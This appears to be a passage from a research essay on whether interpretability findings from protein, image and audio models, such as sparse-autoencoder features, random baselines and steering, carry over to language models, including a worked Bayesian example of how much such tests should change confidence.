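However, a random baseline result applies only to the score tested. Simon and Zou's comparison with protein annotations easily distinguished trained weights from random ones, but the descriptions of text features in large Pythia models did not. The protein result is therefore no reason to trust text descriptions, nor is the Pythia result a reason to distrust a match with Swiss-Prot. Language researchers should follow other fields in running the baseline on whatever score they use.

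The COVID-19 classifiers lost accuracy at new hospitals because they had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from. This was a failure of the models, and saliency maps helped reveal it, so the episode is, if anything, mild evidence for interpretability. It also shows that a model can perform almost perfectly on familiar data for the wrong reason, which is a good reason to look inside language models too.

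Another problem is that a feature's label may not hold outside the data used to choose it. A researcher who names a feature after looking at scans from one hospital assumes that it will track the same thing elsewhere. Language researchers make the same assumption when they name a feature after looking at one collection of text. A feature that is active when characters lie in short stories might be a feature for deception, or it might respond to dialogue in fiction. Testing it on business emails would help distinguish these possibilities.

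The radiology studies don't estimate how often such labels fail elsewhere. The closest evidence is Evo 2's prophage feature, which was reliable in only some genomes.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much one test in biology could reasonably change someone's mind. A safety researcher thinks a method has a 50% chance of working on language models. Biologists then test it on a protein model.

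Suppose the two cases are 40% alike, meaning there is a 40% chance that the method must either work on both kinds of model or fail on both. There is a 60% chance that the two outcomes are unrelated, in which case the method works on the protein model half the time. If the method works on language models, the chance that it works on the protein model is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. If it doesn't work on language models, the chance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%.

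The test is imperfect. A method that works on the protein model passes 90% of the time, and one that doesn't still passes 20% of the time. The chance of a pass is therefore

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 if the method works on language models

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 if it doesn't

Since both possibilities started out equally likely, a pass raises confidence to 0.69/(0.69 + 0.41), or 63%, and a failure lowers it to 0.31/(0.31 + 0.59), or 34%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

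| Situation | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with the structure known to be in the protein model | 63% | 34% |
| 50% chance that the protein model never learned the structure | 59% | 44% |
| Easy test, which methods that don't work pass 60% of the time | 54% | 38% |
| The two cases are 80% alike | 75% | 19% |

In the second row, any method passes 20% of the time if there is nothing to find. The effect of a failure shrinks from 16 points to 6 when we don't know whether the model learned the structure. This is roughly the situation with Geneformer, although the chance that it never learned regulation is probably higher than 50%.

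The easy test might be one without a random baseline. Passing it adds 4 points and failing it takes away 12, so researchers should give more weight to failures on easy tests than to successes. The last row could describe a test on another language model with a planted quirk. If *The Model Organism Lottery* is right, even 80% may be too high for some pairs of language models.

Likeness also limits how much repeated tests can raise confidence. If the two cases are 40% alike, confidence that the method works on language models can never rise above 70%, however many protein tests it passes. Another ten studies of ESM-2 would make people surer that the method works on ESM-2, but beyond a certain point they would need evidence from language models to become surer that it works on those too.

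### One method on several kinds of model

Nobody knows how similar language models are to protein or image models. Studies that run the same method on more than one kind of model can help estimate this. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) based its tests on those for language models and applied them to image encoders, image generators and models that combine images with text. It concludes that SAEs are useful for interpreting and steering vision models too. This is encouraging, but a flawed test could give good results on both kinds of model, so such studies still need baselines.

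*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applied the same procedure to language, vision and audio transformers. It checks whether individual activation values are positive or negative, without training a probe. In an audio model, these signs identified all 50 kinds of everyday sound with an AUC above 0.70, and 47 of them above 0.80. In vision, they detected 11 of 12 broad categories in a model trained on labelled images (average AUC 0.977) and 9 of 12 in DINOv2, which was trained without labels (0.831). The two vision models have the same architecture, so how a model is trained can change the result even when the kind of data stays the same.

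The study also controlled the classifiers' answers by taking the signs of the weights that the final layer uses for a class and adding that pattern to the model's activations. The classifier then always chose that class, whereas a shuffled pattern of the same size never worked. Some of this success is expected. If a class has weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), the matching pattern (1, −1, 1) adds 1.0 to its score, while the shuffled pattern (−1, 1, 1) subtracts 0.6.

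A more useful finding is that how well an entry detected a class was almost unrelated to how well it controlled that class. The rank correlation was 0.01 to 0.02, in line with the result for language. Bouzid and colleagues found a similar gap in radiology, where a good description of when a feature is active often did not predict the effect of raising it. Safety researchers should therefore not assume that a feature that detects harmful behaviour is also the right one to change.

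Other work tests whether models share the features themselves. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied a dictionary shared between several models to CLIP's image encoder, which was not used to train it. After the researchers trained a small adapter and a dictionary specific to CLIP, the full system explained 83% of the variation in CLIP's activations. The shared dictionary explained 48–50% on its own. This suggests some overlap, but SAEs with random directions explained 57% in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The figures aren't directly comparable because the models and procedures differ, but testing a random dictionary with the same adapter would show how much of the 48–50% reflects shared concepts.

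Models that accept both images and text allow a tighter comparison, because the weights are the same and only the input differs. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) could summarise more than 97% of valid features in terms of images, text or both. Features tied to images outnumbered those tied to text in every layer, peaking at 58.1% in layer 15. The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because features from random networks can also be easy to describe.

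Findings about text may not carry over to images, even within one model. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) reports that models that accept both images and text use different mechanisms for the same task depending on the input type. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) reports that SAE features for one concept can also differ between images and text. A safety team that uses typed prompts to build a detector for harmful requests should therefore also test it on screenshots of the same requests.
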